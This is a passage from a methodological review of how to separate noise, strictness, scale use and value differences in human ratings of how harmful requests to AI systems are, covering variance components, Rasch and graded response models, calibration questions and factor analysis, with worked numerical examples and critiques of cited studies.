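If the differences between sessions have a variance of 50, the noise variance is half that, or 25. The remainder in the single-session table was 100, so the other 75 is stable pattern. The disagreement of 200 therefore consists of 100 from strictness, 75 from stable pattern and 25 from noise.

A high correlation between the two sessions can be misleading. For a typical rater in this panel, the correlation across all the items would be (400 + 75) / (400 + 75 + 25), or 0.95. Most of that comes from distinctions that nearly everyone makes, such as scoring a bomb-making request above a question about the weather. Subtracting the item averages lowers the correlation to 75/100, or 0.75. This second figure limits how well a questionnaire could explain the pattern.

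The calculation assumes that noise in one session is unrelated to noise in the next. The noise estimate will be too low if raters remember their earlier answers, and too high if they change their minds for good reasons. Some raters may also be in a harsher mood for an entire session, so it helps to include a term in the model for each rater in each session.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a rater forced to choose between "yes" and "no" may find both reasonable. Such a rater could pick "yes" one week and "no" the next without any change of view.

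Estimating a single rater's noise takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. If noise is roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a noise variance estimated from n pairs of ratings is about √(2/n) times the variance itself. With 20 pairs, the estimate of 25 would have a standard error of about 8, which is precise enough to identify a very erratic rater but not to rank ordinary ones. Pooling 3,000 pairs across the panel would reduce the standard error to about 0.6.

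Very few studies of language data report having the same person label an item more than once. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. They then had 16 people label 50 items for each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. All the items had caused disagreement in earlier studies. Two people gave the same label 66.7% of the time, and one person gave the same label twice 74.2% of the time.

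Their figures for offensive language can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement was stable. Two people disagreed on 31.7% of labels, and one person's two answers disagreed on 25.6%. For yes-or-no labels, the 6.1-point gap is the part that comes from lasting differences between people, if answers on the two occasions are independent. That is about a fifth of the disagreement, and it includes differences in strictness as well as pattern. The items were unusually contested and the group was small, so the share may be quite different elsewhere. A researcher with only one round of labels could easily have mistaken all of the disagreement for differences in perspective.

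Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to classify individual items this way. An item would be subjective if raters disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagreed with themselves. Two experts read the items and labelled them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels were almost unrelated to the agreement figures. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, so the test is inconclusive. The agreement figures for a single item are also bound to be rough with 16 people.

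### Shared and personal taste

Research on beauty has used the full model more than research on harm has. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and to do so again a week later. Before rating, the women looked briefly at every picture in the set so that they could settle on how to use the scale. About half of them rated the pictures according to their own taste, with these results:

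| Share of variance | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Rater-by-item | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Session effects | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Remaining noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Leder and colleagues summarise the balance between personal and shared taste with a "beholder index", the rater-by-item variance divided by the sum of the rater-by-item and item variances. The index was 0.74 for abstract art and 0.36 for faces, so taste was mostly personal for the art and mostly shared for the faces. Counting the rater variance as personal taste too raises the figures to 0.79 and 0.44. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves the rater variance out because it may reflect only scale use, which seems safer until researchers have corrected for scale use.

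Without the second session, the rater-by-item share and the noise for art would have formed a single share of about 69%, and nearly a third of what looked like personal taste would have been noise.

The other half of the women rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. The index fell only slightly, by 0.06 to 0.68 for art and by 0.09 to 0.27 for faces. Leder and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to set aside their own taste in art than in faces, but the two falls are similar and the paper reports no margins of error.

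The shares depend on the response scale and the set of items as well as the kind of judgement. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that people mostly shared their judgements of how masculine a face was, while judgements of trustworthiness were more personal. The shared part was larger when people answered yes or no rather than on a multi-point scale, and when the faces were more diverse. Harm is probably more like trustworthiness than masculinity, because raters can't see it directly, but this is a guess that needs testing by having raters score the same requests on separate occasions.

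### One truth or several

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues use variance components to examine whether a task has one right answer for everyone. They model each person's true label for an item as a shared truth plus a personal deviation, which corresponds to the stable rater-by-item effect. They tested the idea on VariErr, a set of 500 natural language inference problems, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled the problems and explained each label in writing. Two months later, they judged whether all the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written them.

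Chew and colleagues measured variance in log-odds, a scale for probabilities, under two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the variance was 0.55 between problems and 0.09 between annotators. When they counted only cases where annotators later rejected their own label and explanation, the variance was close to zero between problems and 1.41 between annotators. They read this as a sign that disagreement comes from stable tendencies in the annotators. But the second result doesn't show that annotators had different ideas of the correct label. Some may have rejected their own work more often because they labelled carelessly or judged it strictly.

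Annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous problems than on others, though this is partly circular because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous problems. Yet the odds that annotators would reject their own labels were 0.68 times as high on ambiguous problems. People apparently stood by readings that others didn't share, as they would if the problems had more than one reasonable answer.

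For their main test, Chew and colleagues modelled whether a judge accepted a label and its explanation. If there is one shared truth, they reasoned, most of the variance should lie between problems, because some problems are hard for everyone. If there are individual truths, the variance between the people who wrote the labels, and between particular pairs of writer and judge, should be much larger than the variance between problems. The results were:

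| Source of variance | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Problem | 0.94 |
| Pair of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Writer | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better. By their stated criterion, the data don't support this, because the variances for writers and for pairs are both far smaller than the variance for problems. Only the variance between judges is larger than the variance for problems. They treat that as a sign of a personal stance, but a judge who accepts fewer explanations overall is stricter, which doesn't require a personal stance.

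The test also has no term for how a particular judge reacts to a particular problem, which is where a personal truth would show most directly. The variance for pairs is a weak substitute. It comes from only 16 pairs, and in four of them annotators judged their own work, so some of the variance may reflect people favouring their own reasoning. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators could also agree because they learned the same rule of thumb. The data are best described as a mixture of hard problems and strict judges, with weak evidence of anything more personal. Even clearer results wouldn't settle the matter for value judgements, because natural language inference is a task about meaning.

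### Raters without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noisy answers. Non-attitudes come from people who have no opinion, while constructed preferences come from people who form one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In a classic example of constructed preferences, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Constructed preferences still contain some information. Someone who would choose one answer over another 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, even though two of their choices would differ 37.5% of the time.

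Some PRISM raters scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, although the dataset was not designed to include repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a real but unsettled view. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps finding it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This follows largely from their method, since one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

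They also compared PluriHarms prompts that made nearly the same request in different words. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the two prompts' average ratings also differed, at 80 and 65. The change in wording must have shifted many raters in the same direction, so part of the gap is a difference between items rather than noise in individual raters.

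To measure inconsistency across the whole of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For every theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

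A ratio well below 1 means that a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means that those scores vary as much as scores for prompts picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters averaged below 1. Raters with lower ratios tended to give higher harm scores (correlation −0.65), so the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness.

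The paper's abstract states that removing the more inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The body of the paper supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap in average rating between raters below and above the median ratio, so dropping the upper half would raise the whole panel's average by only about 6.6 points.

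The verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of the more consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts (11%), and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11. The published 18.6% is close to 28 out of 150, so it may come from adding the two counts.

A more basic problem is that a rater who distinguishes carefully between prompts can be counted as inconsistent. Suppose a rater scores five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts range from looking up a business address to stalking someone. The variance is 1,000, and if random sets of this rater's scores also have a variance of 1,000, the ratio is 1. The rater could give the same five scores a month later and would still count as inconsistent. Another rater who gives 90 to every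 privacy prompt would have a ratio near 0, even without reading the prompts closely.

The link between inconsistency and permissiveness could arise in the same way. Someone who regards nearly every request about weapons or abuse as gravely harmful will have a high average and little variation within those themes, while someone who objects only to the most explicit requests will have a lower average and more variation. The correlation can therefore appear even if neither person's ratings are noisy. In a model that Ghafouri and colleagues fitted to the ratios, the variance was 0.036 between themes and only 0.008 between raters. The ratio depends much more on the theme than on the person, as expected if some themes contain a wider range of prompts.

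Subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the ratio would remove the distinctions that raters share. It would leave the distinctions that only one rater makes, which can be told apart from noise only if that rater scores the same prompt again. No rater in PluriHarms scored a prompt twice, so it is unclear whether the more permissive raters are less consistent or just distinguish more between prompts.

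## Separating strictness and scale use from values

Two raters with the same view of every item can still give different numbers. If one rarely scores above 70, that rater's average will be lower, and the variance-components model will show a difference in strictness without identifying its cause.

Differences in spread are easier to miss. Suppose two raters agree about three requests, but one scores them 20, 50 and 80 while the other, who dislikes extreme answers, scores them 35, 50 and 65. Both average 50, so they are equally strict. Subtracting the item averages of 27.5, 50 and 72.5 leaves remainders of −7.5, 0 and 7.5 for the first rater and 7.5, 0 and −7.5 for the second. If both raters answer the same way a month later, the model will treat these remainders as a stable pattern, even though the raters don't disagree about any of the requests.

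### Items and raters on one scale

Educational testers have long dealt with strictness, because a pupil's mark shouldn't depend on who reads the essay. They often use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the marker together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to ratings of AI output. With i for items, r for raters and c for the criterion being judged, such as accuracy, their version is

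$$\log\left(\frac{P_{icrk}}{P_{icr(k-1)}}\right) = \theta_i - \delta_c - \rho_r - \tau_{rk}$$

P_icrk is the probability that rater r gives item i the score k on criterion c, and P_icr(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. θ_i is the item's level of the quality being measured. δ_c is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and it drops out if there is only one criterion. ρ_r is the rater's severity, and τ_rk is a threshold for how reluctant this rater is to move from score k−1 to k.

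Suppose the quality being rated is harmfulness, a request has a θ of 1, and δ and τ are zero. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring scores are 1, a probability of 73%. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. The model subtracts the rater's severity from the request's θ, so both are on the same scale, and a rater's severity is the level of harmfulness at which that rater is equally likely to choose either score.

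"Severity" is a confusing term in studies of harm. A severe examiner gives low marks, so a high ρ means low scores, but on a harm scale low scores come from permissive raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech, describes severe raters as less likely to find hateful features in a comment. *VetScore* (2026), which uses a related model to estimate the potential harm of claims in veterinary advice, interprets severity as sensitivity to harm. Comparing results across studies therefore requires checking whether high severity means higher or lower harm scores in each one.

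If two raters have the same thresholds, their log-odds differ by the same amount on every item, so a comparison between them doesn't depend on which items they judged. This helps explain why *Models*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on measurement, gives the Rasch model a special status. But the property follows from an assumption that may be false. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) object that the standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity is constant across everything they judge.

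The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, allows for differences in consistency. Samejima designed it for test questions, but it also works with raters in their place:

$$P(y_{ri} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-d_r(\theta_i - t_{rk})]}$$

Here y_ri is the score that rater r gives item i, and θ_i is again the item's harmfulness. The threshold t_rk is the harmfulness at which the rater has an even chance of answering k or higher. The discrimination d_r is how sharply the rater's answers change with harmfulness. The probability of a score of exactly k is the probability of k or higher minus the probability of k + 1 or higher.

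On a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, a rater with a discrimination of 2 gives a request with a harmfulness of 0.5 a score of 2 in 46% of cases and a score of 0 in 5%. A rater with the same thresholds but a discrimination of 0.5 gives that request a score of 0 in 32% of cases and a score of 3 in 44%. Strictness shifts all of a rater's thresholds together, and scale use also affects their spacing. A rater whose thresholds are far apart gives middle scores to a wide range of items.

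A rater with low discrimination may be careless, or may be ordering the items by a consideration that the other raters ignore. Because both models assume one underlying dimension of harmfulness, telling these explanations apart takes repeated ratings or a model with several dimensions. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* presents a model of this second kind, which gives each cluster of annotators its own scale of severity.

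### Strict raters in OpenAI's summarization data

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the Rasch model on ratings that OpenAI collected in an early study of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Pairs of raters who scored the same summary agreed modestly, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50 depending on the criterion.

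Most raters had a severity near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. T5 had the best raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries from the same news source. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback took the top two places, ahead of even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, including rater 10, had scored one of these two models.

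The new ranking is less secure than it looks because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each source of summaries. They couldn't estimate a version that included all the sources at once. A Rasch model has no natural zero, so each separate fit sets its own. If a fit sets the average severity of its raters to zero, a source that happened to get harsh raters will still look worse than it is. The paper doesn't describe a step that puts the fits on a common scale. Its conclusion that some models only seemed strong because of lenient raters may be right, but showing this would require a joint analysis. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

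There is a strong case in principle for adjusting these ratings, because OpenAI's instructions capped the accuracy score at 5 for any summary containing something the article didn't mention. A rater who gave such a summary a 7 was misapplying a written standard. Raters who judge harm by their own values have no such standard to misapply. The Rasch model also estimates severity from the same ratings it corrects, so it can't distinguish a strict moral view from a preference for large numbers. Separating the two requires information from outside the rating task.

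### Shift and stretch

Calibration questions supply that information. The simplest way to use them is to describe each rater by a straight line:

$$y_{ri} = s_r + m_r w_i + \text{error}$$

The value w_i is the score that the panel as a whole would give if it saw the item as rater r does. The shift s_r moves the rater's answers up or down, and the stretch m_r spreads them out or squeezes them together. Two calibration questions are enough to find both. Suppose the panel and one rater answer as follows:

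| | Panel average | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| First calibration question | 20 | 40 |
| Second calibration question | 80 | 70 |

The panel's answers are 60 points apart and the rater's are 30 apart, so the stretch is 30/60 = 0.5. The shift is 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30. If this rater scores a request at 45, the corrected score is (45 − 30)/0.5 = 30. The 45 is a lower judgement than it looks, because it is only slightly above the 40 this rater gave where the panel gave 20.

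With more than two questions, the researcher regresses the rater's answers on the panel averages. The slope of the fitted line is the stretch and the intercept is the shift. The intercept is the score the rater would give something the panel puts at 0, which is an extreme case, so Benjamin and colleagues measure the shift nearer the middle of the scale, at about 60, where shift and stretch were uncorrelated across their respondents. The rater in the example would give an item with a panel average of 60 a score of 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60, so by their measure this rater has a narrow spread but no shift.

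Correcting one person's scores this way is risky. If the rater had answered the first question 45 instead of 40, the stretch would have been 0.42 and the shift 36.7, and the request's score of 45 would have been corrected to 20 instead of 30. Slips of that size are common. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the errors in a single answer have a combined standard deviation of roughly 18 points. With two calibration questions 60 points apart, a typical person's stretch would have a standard error of about 0.4, larger than the real variation in stretch between people of about 0.3. Even with the 18 questions Benjamin and colleagues used, about half the variance in the estimated stretches was error.

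They therefore correct results for groups. To test whether religious people report higher life satisfaction, for example, they use each person's calibration answers to predict what that person would report for the average level of life satisfaction. They subtract this prediction from the person's actual answer and relate the difference to religiosity. This avoids dividing by a badly estimated stretch, which can produce absurd values when the estimate is close to zero. A study of harm ratings could do the same to compare groups of raters.

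### Anchoring vignettes

An older method uses short descriptions of imaginary people. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed asking survey respondents to rate themselves and then to rate the people in such vignettes on the same scale. Suppose two respondents both rate their health at 3 out of 5. One gives a 2 to an imaginary person with mild back pain, and the other gives that person a 4. The first respondent rates their own health above the imaginary person's and the second rates it below, so their identical 3s mean different things.

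The method relies on everyone understanding the vignette in the same way, and on each person using the scale the same way for the vignette as for themselves. The economist Angus Deaton doubted the first condition. Respondents may feel more or less empathy for the imaginary person and fill in missing details from their own lives. Researchers have developed the method only for scales with a few options, whereas shift and stretch suit a slider from 0 to 100.

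Deaton's criticism is more serious for ratings of harm than for ratings of health. A vignette about someone asking an AI for lock-picking instructions would be close to the rating task, but raters' values may lead them to disagree about how harmful the request is. Using the vignette for calibration would remove that disagreement from the data.

### What calibration questions revealed about well-being

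Benjamin and colleagues gave nine visual questions and nine vignettes to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers living in the United States. The visual questions were about the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and the size of a region on an imaginary continent. The vignettes described the respondent's own life with one change, to memory, access to information, or crime and violence in the neighbourhood. Each topic had a low, a medium and a high version. Respondents also rated 33 aspects of their well-being. Of the 5,970 who finished, 3,358 passed the quality checks and entered the main analysis.

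People used the scale very differently. The shift had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of the stretches lay between 0.4 and 1.6. A 10-point difference on the common scale appears as 4 points with a stretch of 0.4 and as 16 points with a stretch of 1.6. Scale use was fairly stable. When 2,472 people answered the same questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 55% of the variance in shift and 89% of the variance in stretch persisted.

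Married people gave higher answers and spread them less, as did people who attended religious services more often. People with higher incomes and people without a job spread their answers more. But all the demographic variables together explained only 7% of the variance in shift and 14% in stretch, so a researcher cannot correct for scale use from age, income and religion alone.

The habits carried over to the questions about well-being, although the visual questions captured them only weakly. People's average answers to the visual questions had a correlation of 0.12 with their average well-being, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The vignettes may measure the relevant habits better, or people may have projected their own lives into them. Benjamin and colleagues had told respondents to assume that everything else in their lives stayed the same. When they asked about other people's lives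 instead in a follow-up survey, the correlations were almost the same, so the instruction doesn't seem to have caused the higher correlation. Respondents may still project their own lives into both kinds of vignette.

Adjusting for scale use hardly changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income and religiosity, but it did change several of the links with freedom from anxiety. This is because life satisfaction averaged about 70, a level at which different groups used the scale alike, while freedom from anxiety averaged about 55, where they used it differently. A researcher studying harm should therefore include calibration questions whose typical answers are close to those for the harmful items being studied.

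The variance of well-being fell by more than half after adjustment, but about four-fifths of that drop came from removing response errors and only a fifth from correcting for scale use. The adjustment also affected the search for factors. In the raw answers, the second factor correlated 0.67 with the average level of the questions, and Benjamin and colleagues think differences in stretch produced it. In harm ratings, differences in stretch could also produce a factor that contrasts the most harmful items with the least harmful ones, even among raters with identical values.

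As a check, respondents reported their height both in feet and inches and on the 0–100 scale. The standardised coefficient linking the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after adjustment, and for weight it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of the rise occurs because the calculation divides by a standard deviation that excludes response error. The comparison is still encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to correcting scale use.

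### Assumptions and objections

The method needs four assumptions, which Kaiser (2026) lists in the slides *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* much as the paper does. One person's answers must be a straight-line transformation of another's, with a positive slope. Everyone must perceive the calibration questions the same way. Each person must use the scale the same way for the calibration questions and the questions of interest. Errors must be independent, so that an error on one question doesn't help predict the error on another.

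Circles fit the second assumption well, apart from differences in eyesight and screen brightness, but they fit the third less well because someone may use the scale one way for circles and another way for harm. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics and found that about three-fifths of the variance in scale use was common to all the topics. The rest depended on the topic, so neutral questions would not measure it.

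The economists Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Both praised it highly. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, Kaiser (2025) asked for more diverse and reliable samples and for direct comparisons with existing correction methods. According to the later slides, the results may not hold in other cultures, and the analysis could be repeated with different sets of calibration questions to see whether the answers change. Kaiser also points out that a shared way of using the scale need not be linear. Even if all raters agree on what 10, 20, 80 and 90 mean, the step from 10 to 20 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 80 to 90.

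Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, was more concerned about cost. Large surveys have room for at most two or three calibration questions, but the evidence comes from asking many more. Prati suspects the cost of extra questions is one reason anchoring vignettes have not spread in twenty years.

Benjamin (2025), replying for the group in *Authors' response to Unjournal (interim) evaluations*, didn't answer the criticisms one by one because the paper was still under revision, but promised to consider them, particularly the question of how few calibration questions are enough. The revision is to include data from a large representative survey, the Understanding America Study. The existing paper partly answers Prati, since the recommended group estimates showed no detectable bias in its simulations with as few as three questions.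 However, simulations can't show whether three particular questions would satisfy the assumptions with real people. Extra calibration questions are also less of an obstacle for a rating study in which each person already judges 150 items.

### When strictness is a moral view

All of these methods could remove the differences in values that a study is meant to measure. If rater 1 in the invented table believes that an AI should rarely help with anything risky, the 20-point gap between raters 1 and 3 is a moral disagreement, and a correction that closes the gap removes a finding. Many researchers routinely make such a correction by standardising each rater's scores, which means subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. In the invented panel, this step would discard the half of the disagreement that came from strictness, without anyone having checked whether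 it reflected the raters' values.

Research on hate speech has shown that a rater's strictness can depend on content. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 people had rated on ten questions about insult, violence and other aspects of hate. They fitted the Rasch model once to comments targeting Black people and once to comments targeting white people, then compared each rater's two severity estimates. After allowing for how hateful the comments were, the typical Black rater's odds of giving a higher hate score were 1.42 times as high when the comment targeted Black people, compared with 0.97 times for the typical white rater.

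The difference between the groups was clear, but individuals within each group varied widely. The comparison covered 4,276 raters, who averaged at most about six of these annotations each, so the estimates for individuals are rough. Sachdeva and colleagues also fitted a model with a separate term for every combination of the rater's race and the race targeted. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters all gave higher hate scores to comments about their own group. Latinx raters showed no clear tendency to do so, although they provided plenty of data.

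A general preference for high numbers can't easily explain these results, because it would raise a person's scores for both sets of comments and largely cancel in the comparison. The remaining difference may come from raters' values or from a better understanding of how an insult is meant. Sachdeva and colleagues call it sensitivity rather than "bias" because they see no correct answer for raters to deviate from. But their comparison concerns strictness towards one group relative to another, so it doesn't explain why someone scores everything high.

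Neutral calibration questions give the most direct evidence of whether a gap between raters comes from scale use or values. If rater 1 scores circles 12 points higher than rater 3 at the relevant part of the scale, then about 12 of the 20 points between their harm ratings probably come from scale use. The other 8 could be a moral difference or a habit specific to questions about harm. If the two raters score circles alike, a moral explanation becomes more plausible, but it isn't proven, because the correlation for visual questions in the well-being survey was weak. These comparisons are noisy for a single pair of raters and more reliable for groups.

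Researchers should subtract the estimated effect of scale use instead of adding the calibration answers to a regression as a control. Suppose religious raters tend to favour high numbers and also to hold stricter views. Because the two are correlated, a control variable would absorb some of the effect of stricter views along with the effect of scale use. Subtraction removes only the points that the calibration questions predict, provided that raters use the scale the same way for harm as they do for circles.

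Another way to tell scale use from a stricter view is to ask raters whether the AI should answer each request, in addition to how harmful it is. If raters 1 and 3 would both refuse A and B and answer C and D, they want the AI to do the same thing despite their 20-point gap, and scale use is the likelier explanation. If rater 1 would also refuse C, the gap probably reflects a stricter view. Interviews can help too, as one did with the strict psychiatrist who rated answers on mental health. Repeating the ratings will not distinguish the two explanations, because people's scale use persists from one month to the next, as their values may.

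People answer most questionnaires on rating scales, so a correlation between strictness and a value questionnaire may reflect how people use scales rather than their moral views. Suppose that average harm scores and average questionnaire scores each have a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from the same shift, and that they are otherwise unrelated. They would correlate at 0.40 even if values had no influence on the ratings. Questionnaire designers often word half the statements in the opposite direction so that a liking for high numbers cancels out. This works only if people shift their answers equally for both kinds of statement, which Benjamin and colleagues believe nobody has tested, and it doesn't correct for stretch. A study that uses a value questionnaire to explain strictness therefore needs calibration questions too.

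## Extracting factors from the pattern of disagreement

Suppose a researcher has removed the effects of strictness and scale use from the ratings, and one rater still scores a request about drugs 10 points higher than expected. The rater may be reacting only to that request. But if this rater and several others also score other drug requests higher than expected, then one number per rater, the rater's score on a factor, can summarise many of these departures.

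Researchers find factors by subtracting the item and rater averages from the ratings, decomposing what remains, choosing how many factors to keep, rotating them and naming them. The first two steps are arithmetic, but two careful researchers can make different choices in the last three with the same data.

### One factor in the invented table

Subtracting the item and rater averages from the invented table of four raters leaves these remainders:

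| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Rater 2 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Rater 3 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Rater 4 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |

A single factor reproduces every cell. Raters 1 and 3 score +1 on it, and raters 2 and 4 score −1. Items A and C have loadings of +10, and items B and D have loadings of −10. Each remainder is the rater's score multiplied by the item's loading, so for rater 2 and item B it is −1 × −10 = 10. The signs are arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all scores and loadings gives the same products.

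Real tables need more factors and never fit exactly. With f for rater scores, ℓ for item loadings and u for whatever the factors leave over, the remainder for rater r and item i is

$$c_{ri} = f_{r1}\ell_{i1} + f_{r2}\ell_{i2} + \dots + u_{ri}$$

The standard way to find the scores and loadings is singular value decomposition, which extracts the largest factor first, then the largest factor in what is left, and so on. The square of a factor's singular value is the part of the table's sum of squares that the factor accounts for. The sixteen remainders have a sum of squares of 16 × 10² = 1,600. The first singular value is 40, and 40² is also 1,600, so nothing is left for a second factor.

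Skipping the subtraction produces false factors. The raw ratings have singular values of about 219, 40 and 15. The first factor accounts for 96% of the sum of squares, but it reflects little more than all the ratings being positive and everyone scoring A and B above C and D. If the researcher subtracts only the item averages, two factors appear, strictness and the pattern, each with a singular value of 40. Because they are the same size, the software may return any mixture of the two.

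### Principal components and factor analysis

Applying singular value decomposition to centred data is called principal component analysis. It looks for the dimensions that account for the most variation, including variation due to noise. Factor analysis assumes that each item also has variation of its own, and fits the factors only to what the items share:

$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi$$

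Σ is the table of covariances between items, Λ holds the loadings, and Ψ holds the variance that belongs to each item alone.

The choice between factor analysis and principal component analysis can change the results for a short questionnaire, but it makes little difference in a study of 150 requests. If every pair of items correlates at 0.30 because of one factor, factor analysis gives each item a standardised loading of √0.30, or 0.55. Principal component analysis gives 0.69 with four items and 0.56 with forty.

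### How many factors to keep

Any large enough table will produce many factors, even if it contains only random numbers. A popular rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor accounts for more variance than the average item. In a table of random numbers with 100 raters and 150 items, the largest eigenvalue would be about 5, and dozens of others would be above 1. Another common method, the scree plot, shows the factors in order of size and leaves the researcher to judge where the curve flattens.

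Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, directly compares the data with noise. For a rating table, the researcher shuffles each item's remainders among the raters, which destroys any pattern across items. The researcher then centres the shuffled table again and decomposes it. After several hundred repetitions, the researcher keeps the real table's first factor if it is larger than the first factor in 95% of the shuffled tables, and compares the second factor with the shuffled second factors in the same way. In the example with 100 raters and 150 items, chance alone would produce a first factor accounting for roughly 3% of the variation.

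A researcher can also hide a random tenth of the cells, fit models with no factors, one factor, two factors and so on, and see which best predicts the hidden ratings. Adding factors always improves the fit to the visible cells, but once the factors start fitting noise, predictions of the hidden ratings get worse. The hidden cells have to be scattered through the table, since a rater with no visible ratings has no score to predict from.

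Neither method finds all the stable disagreement. In the earlier panel, the stable pattern had a variance of 75, so a factor that accounted for 30 would leave 45 that is stable but not shared. For example, someone whose car was once stolen might always score a lock-picking request high but otherwise judge like everyone else. Factor analysis treats such individual reactions as noise, and they can only be identified as stable by having the same raters score the same items again.

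The number of raters also limits how many factors can appear. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied ratings of AI answers in Indian languages and measured the number of dimensions in the human ratings as

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where each λ is a squared singular value. The invented remainders have one λ of 1,600, so d is 1. If two factors were equally large, d would be 2. Mukherjee and colleagues had three ratings per item and note that d therefore could not exceed 3, however many ways there are for people to differ. Subtracting the item averages lowers the limit to 2, because the three remainders for each item must add up to zero.

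### False factors

Parallel analysis screens out factors that arise by chance, but not those that come from real regularities unrelated to values. Differences in stretch are one such regularity, and another arises with yes-or-no ratings when some items get many more yeses than others.

Suppose that raters differ only in strictness. Ninety per cent call two severe requests harmful, and the strictest 10% also call two milder requests harmful. Answers within each pair correlate perfectly, but a severe and a mild request correlate at only 0.11, because most people who said yes to the severe one said no to the mild one. The four items have eigenvalues of 2.2 and 1.8, which suggest two factors of similar size even though the raters differ on only one dimension. Subtracting each rater's average doesn't solve this, because greater strictness changes only some answers from no to yes rather than shifting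 them all equally.

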